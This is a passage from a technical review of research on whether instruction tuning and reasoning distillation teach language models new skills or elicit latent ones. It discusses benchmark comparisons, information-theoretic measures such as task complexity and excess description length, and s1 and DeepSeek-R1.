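Scores rose as the tuning data came closer to the test, though the trend was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The model in the third row was tuned without entailment data, yet it beat the prompted base model by 15 points on QNLI and 10 on MNLI. Bigoulaeva and colleagues write that tuning never let a model solve a task that its base model couldn't solve when given examples. That holds for their six unfamiliar tasks but not for QNLI, where the prompted base model scored close to chance.

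Practice on other kinds of reading may have taught part of the skill. Or two examples may have been too few to show the base model what "entailment" meant, in which case the prompt limited its performance. Prompting with 20 or 30 examples would help distinguish between these explanations.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also argue that their findings count against claims that language models pose an existential threat, because the models extend patterns from pretraining rather than make truly novel inferences. The experiments are much too narrow to support that conclusion. They used models of at most 13 billion parameters and one pass over a small tuning set, so they don't show what longer training or reinforcement learning can do with a larger model.

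### Progress that only tuning reveals

Another way to separate the contributions of pretraining and tuning is to hold the tuning fixed and vary the amount of pretraining. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) applied the same tuning to copies of the billion-parameter OLMo saved at successive points in its pretraining.

The researchers tested each copy with four worked examples before tuning it. Scores on some datasets improved early in pretraining and then leveled off. Scores on three others never improved. These were MNLI, BoolQ and XSum (summarizing news articles). The table shows the average number of points tuning added for each group of datasets.

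| Pretraining steps | Gain on tasks the base model had learned | Gain on MNLI, BoolQ and XSum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 18,000 | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| 342,000 | 0.4 | 28.6 |
| 505,000 | 3.0 | 30.4 |
| 738,000 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Final model | −0.5 | 29.0 |

Someone who tested only the base model would have seen no progress on MNLI, BoolQ or XSum from the start of pretraining to the end. Yet the same tuning was worth almost five times as much on a well-pretrained copy as on the earliest one. Pretraining had been improving the model at these tasks in a way that four examples couldn't reveal. (One sentence in the paper has earlier copies gaining more from tuning, but the table of results shows the opposite.)

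The gains from tuning stop growing about halfway through pretraining, so pretraining did not keep adding hidden ability. On HellaSwag, tuning didn't help any copy, not even the early ones that did badly. It hadn't helped FLAN on that test either.

These results rule out the idea that the tuning data supply the whole skill, because a copy with 1,000 steps of pretraining was tuned on the same data and gained only six points. But the results don't prove that the final model could already judge entailment before tuning. For MNLI and XSum, Sun and Dredze tuned on up to 6,000 examples of the task itself, with three passes over them. More pretraining may have given the model the skill, or it may have helped the model learn the skill faster from those examples.

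Sun and Dredze also varied the format of the test prompts. After tuning, early copies did well only if the prompts matched the format of the tuning data, while later copies did about as well with plain English instructions. At least some of the ability to follow instructions therefore came from pretraining.

Tuning also made some models worse at other kinds of tasks. Copies tuned on a classification task scored 61 percent lower than their base model, on average, when asked to write summaries or questions, but copies tuned on writing tasks kept their base model's performance at classification.

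### A 33-point loss on arithmetic

Tuning models for general use can also lower their scores, as it did for InstructGPT on some benchmarks. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) report some very large drops in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* They compared base and tuned models on GSM8K's grade-school math problems and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right.

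| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 56.71 | 61.86 | 73.92 | 81.27 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 96.21 | 97.42 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| Kimi K2, 1T | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

Without examples in the prompt, the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 32.67 points below its base model on arithmetic. Taken at face value, this suggests that tuning made the model much worse at arithmetic.

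The testing conditions make that very doubtful. For the base models, the software began each of the 20 attempts with a different first token, which produces varied solutions. For the tuned models, it sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which makes a model choose nearly the same tokens every time. The base models therefore had roughly 20 real attempts at each problem, while the tuned models had little more than one. This matters a lot because a model with only an 11 percent chance of solving each problem on a single attempt would solve about 90 percent of them within 20 independent attempts.

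The tuned models also had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format. The base models could answer in any format, and a small helper model then extracted their answers.

Eight worked examples raised the tuned Llama 3's score from 58.15 to 91.51 without changing its parameters, so it could already do the arithmetic. Of the eight tuned models that Munjal and colleagues list, seven scored between 58 and 72 zero-shot, although they range from 3 billion to a trillion parameters. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, scored 84.84. The low scores are much more likely to come from trouble with the output format than from weak arithmetic, which would have to affect every model except the smallest.

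The untuned Llama 3 still leads by 3.86 points after eight examples, but the difference in sampling could account for that. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left a comparison with identical sampling for later work.

Base models also tended to win on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. But many of the benchmark's answers are small whole numbers, such as points on a risk scale, so a model making 20 varied attempts can easily guess one correctly. The untuned 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 93 percent on the diagnosis questions. The table also probably contains an error, since base models from two different developers have identical scores in six of the seven categories.

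### Facts that become harder to recall

*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) provides better evidence of a loss because it compares base and tuned models on the same prompts. Khalil and Mourad asked for the areas of 100 places and accepted answers within 5 percent. A completion prompt is an unfinished sentence, such as "The total area of Vygozero is", rather than a question. The last two columns show how often the right answer appeared in at least one of a small number of samples.

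| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Base, any sample | Tuned, any sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | 88 | 59 | 58 | 95 | 69 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 72 | 37 | 32 | 84 | 47 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 72 | 64 | 64 | 82 | 77 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12B | 71 | 63 | 66 | 90 | 87 |

The tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did no better with completion prompts than in chat, so the chat format can't be the reason for its 30-point deficit. Khalil and Mourad chose each model's best prompt wording using the same 100 places they scored it on, which makes the scores a little too high, but they did this for every model.

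The gap was smaller in a larger test of 475 questions on six kinds of fact. The base Gemma 3 scored 68.4 and the tuned version 56.8, even though the tuned version had worked examples and could check its answers with yes-or-no questions. The loss was greatest for exact numbers. On questions about which countries share a border, the base model scored 95.8 and the tuned version 94.6.

Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model forgot facts. They may be right, but they drew only 8 to 12 samples for each question. If tuning makes a model's answers more alike, fewer distinct answers will appear in a small sample, and a fact the model has become unlikely to state will look forgotten. Elicitation can also produce such losses, because probabilities must sum to one, so training that makes some responses more likely makes others less likely.

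The size of the loss depends on the developer's method. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 come from the same company and are the same size, but tuning lowered one's score by 8 points and the other's by about 30. Other comparisons are also mixed. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), base models generally beat their chat versions on specialist knowledge, most clearly for Llama 2 and Mistral, but tuning did Llama 3.1 little harm and sometimes helped. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 94 tasks about population statistics. The tuned model matched or beat its base model in every family, and on a number of tasks its score rose from zero.

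*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, a 2024 ICML paper, made the strongest claims. It found that instruction tuning adds no knowledge or skills and that tuning all of a model's parameters degrades its knowledge. Gemma 3's losses are consistent with the claim about degradation. The claim that tuning adds no knowledge or skills is too sweeping, because Raghavendra and colleagues taught a model recent news by tuning it.

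### Base models that have already practiced

All of these comparisons rely on the base model being untuned. That was nearly true of GPT-3. Sanh and colleagues pointed out that web text contains some explicit exercises, but nobody had deliberately added large collections of instructions, as developers now do.

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents one such recipe in detail. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained the model on about 6 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, and then on another 100 billion tokens in a stage called midtraining. The result of these stages, plus some training on long documents, is still called a base model. Nearly half of the midtraining text is material of the following kinds:

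| Midtraining data | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| FLAN's instructions and answers | 5.0 |
| Tülu 3, a collection for instruction tuning | 1.1 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 |
| Worked reasoning | 8.3 |
| Synthetic math | 19.2 |

Olmo 3's "untuned" base model was trained on about 20 times as much FLAN data as the original FLAN model, most of it from the later, larger version of the collection. Its developers say they included instruction and reasoning data to prepare the model for later tuning.

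Much of the rest is training on the kinds of tasks the benchmarks test. The developers generated 100 similar problems for each of 7,500 training problems from a well-known math benchmark. They had created another portion of the math data to improve GSM8K scores, and in a trial run, 5 billion tokens of it raised the score by 38 points. They removed the benchmarks' own test items, but a base model trained this way doesn't show what a model learns from ordinary web text.

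The midtraining data pool for the previous version, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), already contained 17 billion tokens of FLAN. Most developers publish much less about their training data. Kodama and Oda (2026), in *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, could not establish whether the base versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 had trained on instructions. Even a developer who adds no instruction data may collect some by accident, because the web now contains so much text written by chatbots. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses OpenAI's older davinci-002 as its main base model partly for this reason, calling it relatively "clean".

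Adding a modest share of instruction data to pretraining makes a noticeable difference. Kodama and Oda continued the pretraining of four small models with different proportions of instruction data. With no instruction data and no later tuning, the models did very badly on a conversation test. Most of the improvement came as the proportion rose from zero to 20 percent. In *UltraBERT* (2026), instructions and answers made up 2.5 percent of the pretraining text, and the model could answer multiple-choice questions zero-shot without any tuning.

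When a recent base model does well with a good prompt, the ability may have come from earlier instruction data even if later tuning didn't supply it. Comparing that model with its tuned version measures the effect of a second round of instruction data. The comparison will therefore tend to understate what such data contribute overall and to favor the view that the ability was latent, meaning present before tuning. This problem particularly affects the results on Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemma 3. It affects those on the first OLMo less, because its developers had not deliberately included instruction data.

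A copy of Olmo 3 saved before midtraining would be a fairer stand-in for GPT-3, since its developers kept instruction data out of the first stage of training. Even that copy would not be entirely comparable, because the developers chose web pages using a filter trained on examples of good text that included conversations with chatbots. They then repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times.

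## Measuring how much information tuning adds

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues asked how many bits of added information a base model needs to reach a given score. One of their base models was the Olmo 3 checkpoint from before midtraining.

Suppose that placing 500 characters of text before each problem in a math test raises a model's score from 10 percent to 70 percent. Five hundred characters can't contain the rules of arithmetic, the meanings of English words and a method for turning a word problem into a calculation, so most of what the task requires must already have been in the model. This wouldn't follow if the model had needed a gigabyte of extra material, which could have supplied nearly everything.

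Counting bits also lets researchers compare different kinds of evidence about the superficial alignment hypothesis on one scale, such as the URIAL prompt, LIMA's examples and Chen and colleagues' retrained final layer.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task $T$ by its possible inputs $x$, a probability distribution $p$ over them, and a function $S$ that scores an answer. For math problems, $S$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The score of a program $P$ is its average over the inputs:

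$$\text{score}_T(P)=E_{x\sim p}\big[S(x,P(x))\big].$$

The complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}.$$

Now let the program read the weights of a language model, $\theta$, without counting them toward its length. Writing $P_\theta$ for a program with this access, the conditional complexity is

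$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

The difference between them is the information that the model contains about the task at that score:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta).$$

Suppose, for example, that the shortest program that solves 90 percent of the problems is 50 million bits long without a model and 5,000 bits long when it can call one. The model then contains 49,995,000 bits of information about the task, or 99.99 percent of the information needed to solve that many problems.

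In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have a high $C(T_\delta)$ and a low $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$. Both conditions are necessary. Chess, for example, has a low complexity even without a model, because a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, although no computer could ever finish the search. A short program that uses a model to play chess would therefore be little evidence of what the model has learned.

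Nobody knows how to find the shortest program that solves math word problems without a pretrained model, or can therefore measure $I(T_\delta;\theta)$ directly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the conditional complexity. They also apply their methods to untrained networks as a partial substitute for measuring the unconditional complexity.

### Prompts, examples and weights as programs

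Each program in the experiments is a Python script with a file of data or weights. The program's length is the combined size of the script and the file, not counting the language model or the standard software libraries.

The researchers compress text using the model's own predictions. In arithmetic coding, a token to which the model assigns probability $q$ takes about $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. A worked example of 60 tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, would take 120 bits, compared with 1,920 for the same text stored as 240 ordinary characters at 8 bits each.

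This makes it possible to turn three kinds of adaptation into programs:

- **A prompt.** The file holds a few compressed examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task. The program decompresses them and places them before every question.
- **A small dataset.** The program decompresses a batch of examples, trains the model on it, uses the updated model to decompress the next batch, and so on. By the end it has rebuilt the tuned model without storing any of its weights.
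- **Adapter weights.** An adapter is a small set of new parameters added to a frozen model. In the common method LoRA, the change to a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs takes $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ numbers, where the rank $r$ sets the adapter's size. The file stores each number in 16 bits.

Programs that include adapters are long. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives about 2.5 million adapter parameters at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32. At 16 bits per parameter, these adapters take up about 40 million and 1.3 billion bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used a version of LoRA that learns to save bits by lowering the rank and precision of each part.

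They ran each method with many settings and kept the best score at each program length. In general, prompts scored best among the shortest programs, small datasets at medium lengths, and adapters among the longest.

### A few thousand bits

Given no examples, the three base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school math. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of 545 characters of plain text, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2 percent. A 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter version's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43.

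Most of the 4,358 bits went to the script, which had nothing to do with math. The prompting script takes 3,704 bits, leaving about 650 for examples, and the script for training on a small dataset takes 2,832, leaving about 1,530. Even the script that runs the base model without any help takes 2,952. So the examples that unlocked most of the model's performance on GSM8K contained at most a couple of hundred bytes of information that the model couldn't predict for itself. This is strong evidence that the larger Olmo 3 could already do grade-school math after ordinary pretraining.

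Further gains took much longer programs. One of 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as long, reached 78.4 percent, and the researchers could not do substantially better with even longer ones. This helps to reconcile LIMA with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that accuracy keeps rising over thousands of examples, since a little information can produce most of the score while the last few points take far more.

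The results also weaken Chen and colleagues' test, which counted a change as superficial if retraining the final layer could produce it. On Olmo 3, retraining only the final layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, while other methods changed deeper layers and scored higher with fewer bits. A change deep in the network can therefore be described in few bits, and the part of Llama-2-chat's math gain that retraining the final layer did not reproduce may have needed little new information.

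### Pretraining raises the ceiling, post-training shortens the program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared untrained, pretrained and post-trained versions of two models, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. They used GSM8K and IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions that software can check, such as writing only in lowercase.

With an untrained copy of Olmo 3, no program scored above 1.1 percent on GSM8K, although some could train the network on as many as 395,000 math examples. With the pretrained copy, the best score was 67.6 percent. On IFEval the best score rose from 26.6 to 68.5. (An untrained network probably gets some IFEval items right by accident, since one of the rules is to avoid commas.)

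Pretraining was therefore clearly necessary. But reaching 67.6 percent took about 5 million bits, roughly the size of a 100,000-word novel in plain text, and that many worked problems could teach a model a lot. Pretraining may have given the model all the math it needed, or just enough language and arithmetic to learn the rest quickly.

After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. The pretrained Olmo 3 needed 500 times as many bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 2,500 times as many on IFEval. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best scores, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent on IFEval.

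This result is expected whether tuning makes a model's abilities easier to reach or trains the model on the test tasks. The post-training data for both models included training material for both tests, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the effect. They added tests of translation and entailment to separate the two explanations, but the scores they quote in the text come from GSM8K and IFEval.

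Midtraining also complicates the comparison. The researchers count only the first stage as pretraining, so the two copies of Olmo 3 differ by 150 billion tokens of later text as well as by post-training. Those tokens include the FLAN data and synthetic math that Olmo 3's developers deliberately added. The difference for SmolLM3 is 3.2 trillion tokens. Some of the shortening may therefore come from training that would usually count as improving the base model.

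The most problematic figure also comes from SmolLM3, whose GSM8K score before post-training kept rising until the program reached about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each take 48 billion bits, so this program almost certainly contained a complete tuned copy of the model. Because such a copy would replace every weight, the score is no evidence that the original weights held the ability.

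The 6.2 gigabytes used to store the tuned weights greatly overstate how much information tuning needed. Tuning produced those weights from a dataset that the researchers put at about 30 million bits. If the training can be repeated exactly, a program containing the data and the training recipe would rebuild the same weights from about 1,600 times fewer bits.

### Tuning with 13 parameters

Another way to limit the information that tuning can add is to train very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully tuned one. Closing 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The pattern held across several model families, model sizes and kinds of task.

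At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits. They were chosen at random, so nobody had to search for a special set that controlled the ability. But the first half of the gap may be easier to close than the rest, since learning the answer format alone can raise a score a lot, as it did in Kung and Peng's experiments. A hundred parameters might be enough for that, in which case the result would be weak evidence about harder skills. Closing 95 percent of the gap is better evidence, and even 10,000 parameters hold only 160,000 bits.

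In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) generated fixed random patterns of change to a model's weight matrices, then used reinforcement learning to train only the numbers that set the strength of each pattern. With 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, the tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 rose from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K. With 120, it reached 95 percent. Supervised tuning on worked solutions reached only 83 percent with 13 numbers and 84 percent with 120.

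Morris and colleagues think the difference comes from the training signal. A worked solution contains many details of wording that don't matter, and supervised tuning trains the model to reproduce all of them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions, and the only new information is whether each one was right. That is at most one bit per attempt, which a small update can store much more easily than the wording of worked solutions.

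Much of the 15-point gain from training 13 numbers may come from fitting the test setup. In another of the paper's tables, which uses a different setup, the same model scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K before this training and 91.8 percent after it. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. Across six math tests, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3 to 50.1, about two thirds of the gain from training every parameter. Training 196 numbers achieved 87 percent of that gain.

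These experiments started from an instruction-tuned model, so they can't show how much information the instruction tuning added. Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama 3 improved less than Qwen, and barely at all when Morris and colleagues trained fewer than five parameters.

Small models needed larger updates to approach their best performance. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* similarly reports that 29 worked solutions from a stronger model greatly improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. If that holds more generally, evidence that a little tuning can elicit a large model's abilities doesn't show the same for the small models that beat GPT-3.

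### Excess description length

The length of a training set overstates what a model learns from it, because some of the data may already be familiar or too random to teach anything. Donoway and colleagues correct for this with excess description length (EDL). They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of a model. Both know the questions in a training set, but only Alice knows the answers. She compresses the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob, and both train their copies on it in the same way. They repeat this with the updated model for each remaining answer, so Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice.

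If $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model just before it trains on answer $y_i$, the cost of sending all $n$ answers is

$$\text{MDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Training may continue for further passes over the data. Let $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ be the average cost in bits of a new answer under the final model $\theta^*$. Then

$$\text{EDL}=\text{MDL}-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

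Suppose Alice sends four labels, and the final model gives the right label a probability of 1/2 on every new question. Each new label then takes 1 bit to encode.

| Label | Probability before training on it | Cost in bits | Excess over the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | 3 |

Alice sent 7 bits. Sending four new labels would still take 4 bits, so the EDL is 3 bits. Those 3 bits are the part of the message that made the model better at predicting new answers.

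If the labels had been coin flips, each would take 1 bit to encode before training and 1 bit after it. The EDL would be $4-4=0$, even if the model had memorized all four labels. Researchers can therefore check their measurement by shuffling the labels. If the EDL is clearly positive after shuffling, something is wrong with the measurement.

### How elicitation and teaching differ as data grow

Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to follow different patterns in elicitation and teaching. In elicitation, the model already has the ability, and the examples only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. The first examples provide most of that information, so EDL per example falls as more are added, and the total stays small. In teaching, EDL per example may rise before it falls, and the total is large.

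They explain the rise with a toy model. A task consists of $K$ separate concepts, each training example covers one of them at random, and knowing a concept saves $\Delta$ bits on every question about it. After $n$ examples, or $u=n/K$ for each concept on average, the expected EDL per example is

$$\Delta\left(\frac{1-e^{-u}}{u}-e^{-u}\right).$$

With 100 concepts and $\Delta=1$, this gives 0.05 bits per example after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. Early on, each example helps with only one concept in 100, so the model still fails most new questions. As the model learns more concepts, it can apply them to more of the test. After about 179 examples, most new examples repeat concepts it already knows.

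The best evidence for the distinction between eliciting and teaching comes from changing what a model knows before the test. Donoway and colleagues report that when only prior knowledge differed, models first taught multiplication in ordinary notation needed 10 to 100 times less information for a later multiplication task, which then behaved like elicitation. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports the wider experiments across several model families and tasks, including arithmetic, reading, science questions and following instructions. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and a single example was sometimes enough to reach much of that performance.

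The shape of the curve is less reliable on its own. Instruction tuning also teaches a format, which is quick to learn, so EDL per example can fall at first, as in elicitation, and rise later when the model starts to learn the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words of the answer. The curve might also rise when tuning teaches no new skill. A collection such as FLAN's contains dozens of tasks, and a model that could already do all of them might still need an example of each to learn what the instructions refer to. Its curve could then rise for the same reason as in the toy model.

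Adapters also seem to have different limits in the two kinds of learning. Donoway and colleagues found that adapters start to do worse than full tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter in elicitation, and at 1 bit or more in teaching. For an adapter with 2.5 million parameters, that is about 25,000 to 250,000 bits in elicitation and at least 2.5 million in teaching. They have no theory that predicts these values.

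### Upper bounds, no dividing line and hidden costs

Every program length in these experiments is an upper bound, since a shorter program might exist. For example, Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that ordinary file compression would have made the models' weights about 20 percent smaller, but they left it out because it was slow. They also tried combining a small dataset with a few trained parameters and got no improvement. This could mean that their program lengths are near the minimum, or only that this combination was a poor one.

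The program's length is only an upper bound on the information that tuning adds. A short program therefore proves that the model needed little extra information, but a long one, such as SmolLM3's 6.2 gigabytes, may only mean that the researchers used a wasteful method.

A related weakness of EDL is that it depends on the training procedure. A lower learning rate can make the model improve more slowly, so more of the answers take many bits to send, even if the final model is the same. EDL comparisons are fair only when the training procedure is the same.

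Neither measure gives a number of bits at which elicitation ends and teaching begins. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to pick one and instead report the whole trade-off between program length and score. In the NeurIPS experiments, a smooth S-shaped curve fits the relation between trained parameters and performance, with no break that could serve as a boundary. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found that models need fewer trained parameters to learn behaviors they already have than new ones, but the difference disappears if training changes too few parameters or all of them. Li and Liu's definition does draw a line, based on whether the base model could realistically have produced an output, but that line does not depend on program length. A few examples might teach a model to combine steps that it had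 never combined, and the program would still be short.

Short programs can also be very hard to find. Morris and colleagues' update is 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so there are $2^{208}$ possible updates of that size, about $4\times10^{62}$. To find a good one, they made three passes over all 7,500 GSM8K problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass. Each run therefore took 90,000 solutions, and they repeated the runs with seven learning rates and three random seeds. Task complexity does not include this work. Someone who has only the base model and no training problems may be unable to use an ability that requires only a 208-bit update.

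### What a test of GPT-3's generation would require

All of these methods need a model's weights, either to train them or to compute the predictions that compress the text. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an interface, and Google did not release LaMDA-PT. For GPT-3, prompts are the easiest to start with. Plain English text takes at most 8 bits per character, so a 1,000-character prompt adds no more than 8,000 bits to a program, even without using GPT-3's predictions to compress it. Researchers could look for the shortest prompt with which GPT-3 matches a small tuned model. The few-shot scores suggest that this prompt would be short on some tasks.

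InstructGPT's main result raises another difficulty because its scores come from human preferences. Tracing the trade-off between program length and score requires testing many programs, and raters would have to judge the answers from each. A reward model could replace the raters, but a short program might then score well by imitating a style. So far, EDL applies only to supervised tuning, so it doesn't cover InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

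T0 is the most promising case because both it and its base model, T5+LM, are public. Researchers could look for the shortest program that raises T5+LM's score on the entailment test RTE from 51.8 percent to T0's 81.2, then try the same methods on an untrained network of the same design. Using compression would overstate how much information T5+LM needs, because it is bad at continuing text and would take more bits than GPT-3 to encode the same examples.

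Counting only the answers, as EDL does, would largely avoid that problem. An RTE label is yes or no, so encoding each one takes about 1 bit when the model is near chance. If 500 labeled pairs brought T5+LM close to T0's score, the answers would have supplied about 500 bits, and it would be hard to argue that T0 had needed 13 billion tokens of tuning to learn entailment. If the score kept rising over many thousands of pairs and an untrained network did not improve, pretraining would have supplied a foundation and tuning a substantial part of the skill.

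## Small models tuned on worked reasoning

In 2025, small tuned models again beat much larger ones, this time after training on long worked solutions. These solutions can run to thousands of words, as the model writing them tries an approach, checks the result and starts again if something looks wrong. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to reason or brings out an ability it already had, much as they did about FLAN and T0.

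### From 1,000 solutions to 800,000

For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected about 59,000 difficult questions, mostly in math, and had Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, write out its reasoning on each. They kept 1,000, favoring questions that two Qwen 2.5 models had failed and that called for long solutions. Tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips. If the tuned model, s1, starts to end its reasoning too early while answering, the software blocks the stop and adds the word "Wait", which can lead the model to find a mistake.

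The Chinese company DeepSeek worked on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and several smaller models distilled from it, meaning they were tuned on solutions R1 helped produce. DeepSeek made these smaller models by tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which were worked reasoning.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 hard problems from a US high-school competition, MATH-500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

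| Model | Parameters | Trained to reason at length | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled into Qwen | 1.5 billion | yes | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen | 7 billion | yes | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen | 32 billion | yes | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| s1 | 32 billion | yes | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, s1's starting point | 32 billion | no | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
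| GPT-4o | undisclosed | no | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | no | 39.2 | 90.2 | 59.1 |
| o1-preview | undisclosed | yes | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| R1 | 671 billion | yes | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek-V3 on both math tests, although V3 has 96 times as many parameters. V3 uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it does about five times as much computing per token as the smaller model. V3 scored ten points higher on the science questions.

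Unlike GPT-3 in the earlier comparisons, these rivals had also been tuned. GPT-4o and V3 had been tuned to follow instructions, though not to reason at length, and OpenAI's o1-preview was a reasoning model. Since OpenAI hasn't disclosed o1-preview's size, s1's win over it on math doesn't show that a small model beat a large one. The margin was about four AIME problems, and s1's question pool included AIME problems from 1983 to 2021, so s1 was trained on the same kind of problem it was tested on. Size still helped among the models trained to reason at length, as R1 scored higher than every model distilled from it.

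### Activated, or learned from a stronger model

Muennighoff and colleagues think s1 could already reason after pretraining and that the 1,000 solutions only activated the ability. They compare this to LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis, and one of them repeats the argument in a dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026). Tuning on all 59,000 solutions gave 53.3 percent on AIME, only one problem more than the 50.0 percent from the selected 1,000. An automatic grader judged 53.6 percent of those 1,000 solutions correct. A model is unlikely to learn much reliable math from solutions that are wrong nearly half the time, but it can still learn from them how to organize a long attempt.

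However, AIME's 30 problems are too few to show that more data doesn't help. The 95 percent confidence interval for training on the full set runs from 13 points worse than the selected 1,000 examples to 20 points better. The choice of examples also seems to matter, since training on 1,000 random ones gave only 36.7 percent.

It is more plausible here than it was in 2021 that tuning taught the model something new. Most of FLAN's and T0's training answers were short, such as a label or a translated sentence, and showed no working. Each of R1's solutions lays out a method, and R1 was much stronger than the model being tuned. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model without R1's solutions, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on math, code and science problems. That model scored 47.0 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled model of the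 same size. The distilled model evidently learned something from R1's solutions that the other model had not found by itself, although a different training method might have found it.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, applied Lin and colleagues' token-by-token comparison to the distilled 32-billion-parameter model. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, given the same text so far, disagreed with it mostly about words like "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Disagreement was highest at the start of a sentence, at about 40 percent of tokens, and soon fell to about 15 percent as the sentence went on. This pattern resembles the superficial changes that Lin and colleagues found in chat models. But chat models and their base models agree more as an answer goes on, whereas here disagreement settled at around 30 percent over the course of the answer.

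Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. The difference in size could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it, because a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model agreed closely with the large one throughout. Writing "wait" is also probably more than a matter of style if it leads the model to check a wrong answer.

### Letting the base model try again

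A more direct way to test whether an ability was already latent in the base model is to give that model many attempts at the same problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* on models trained with reinforcement learning, in which software rewarded a model's own solutions if the final answer was correct.

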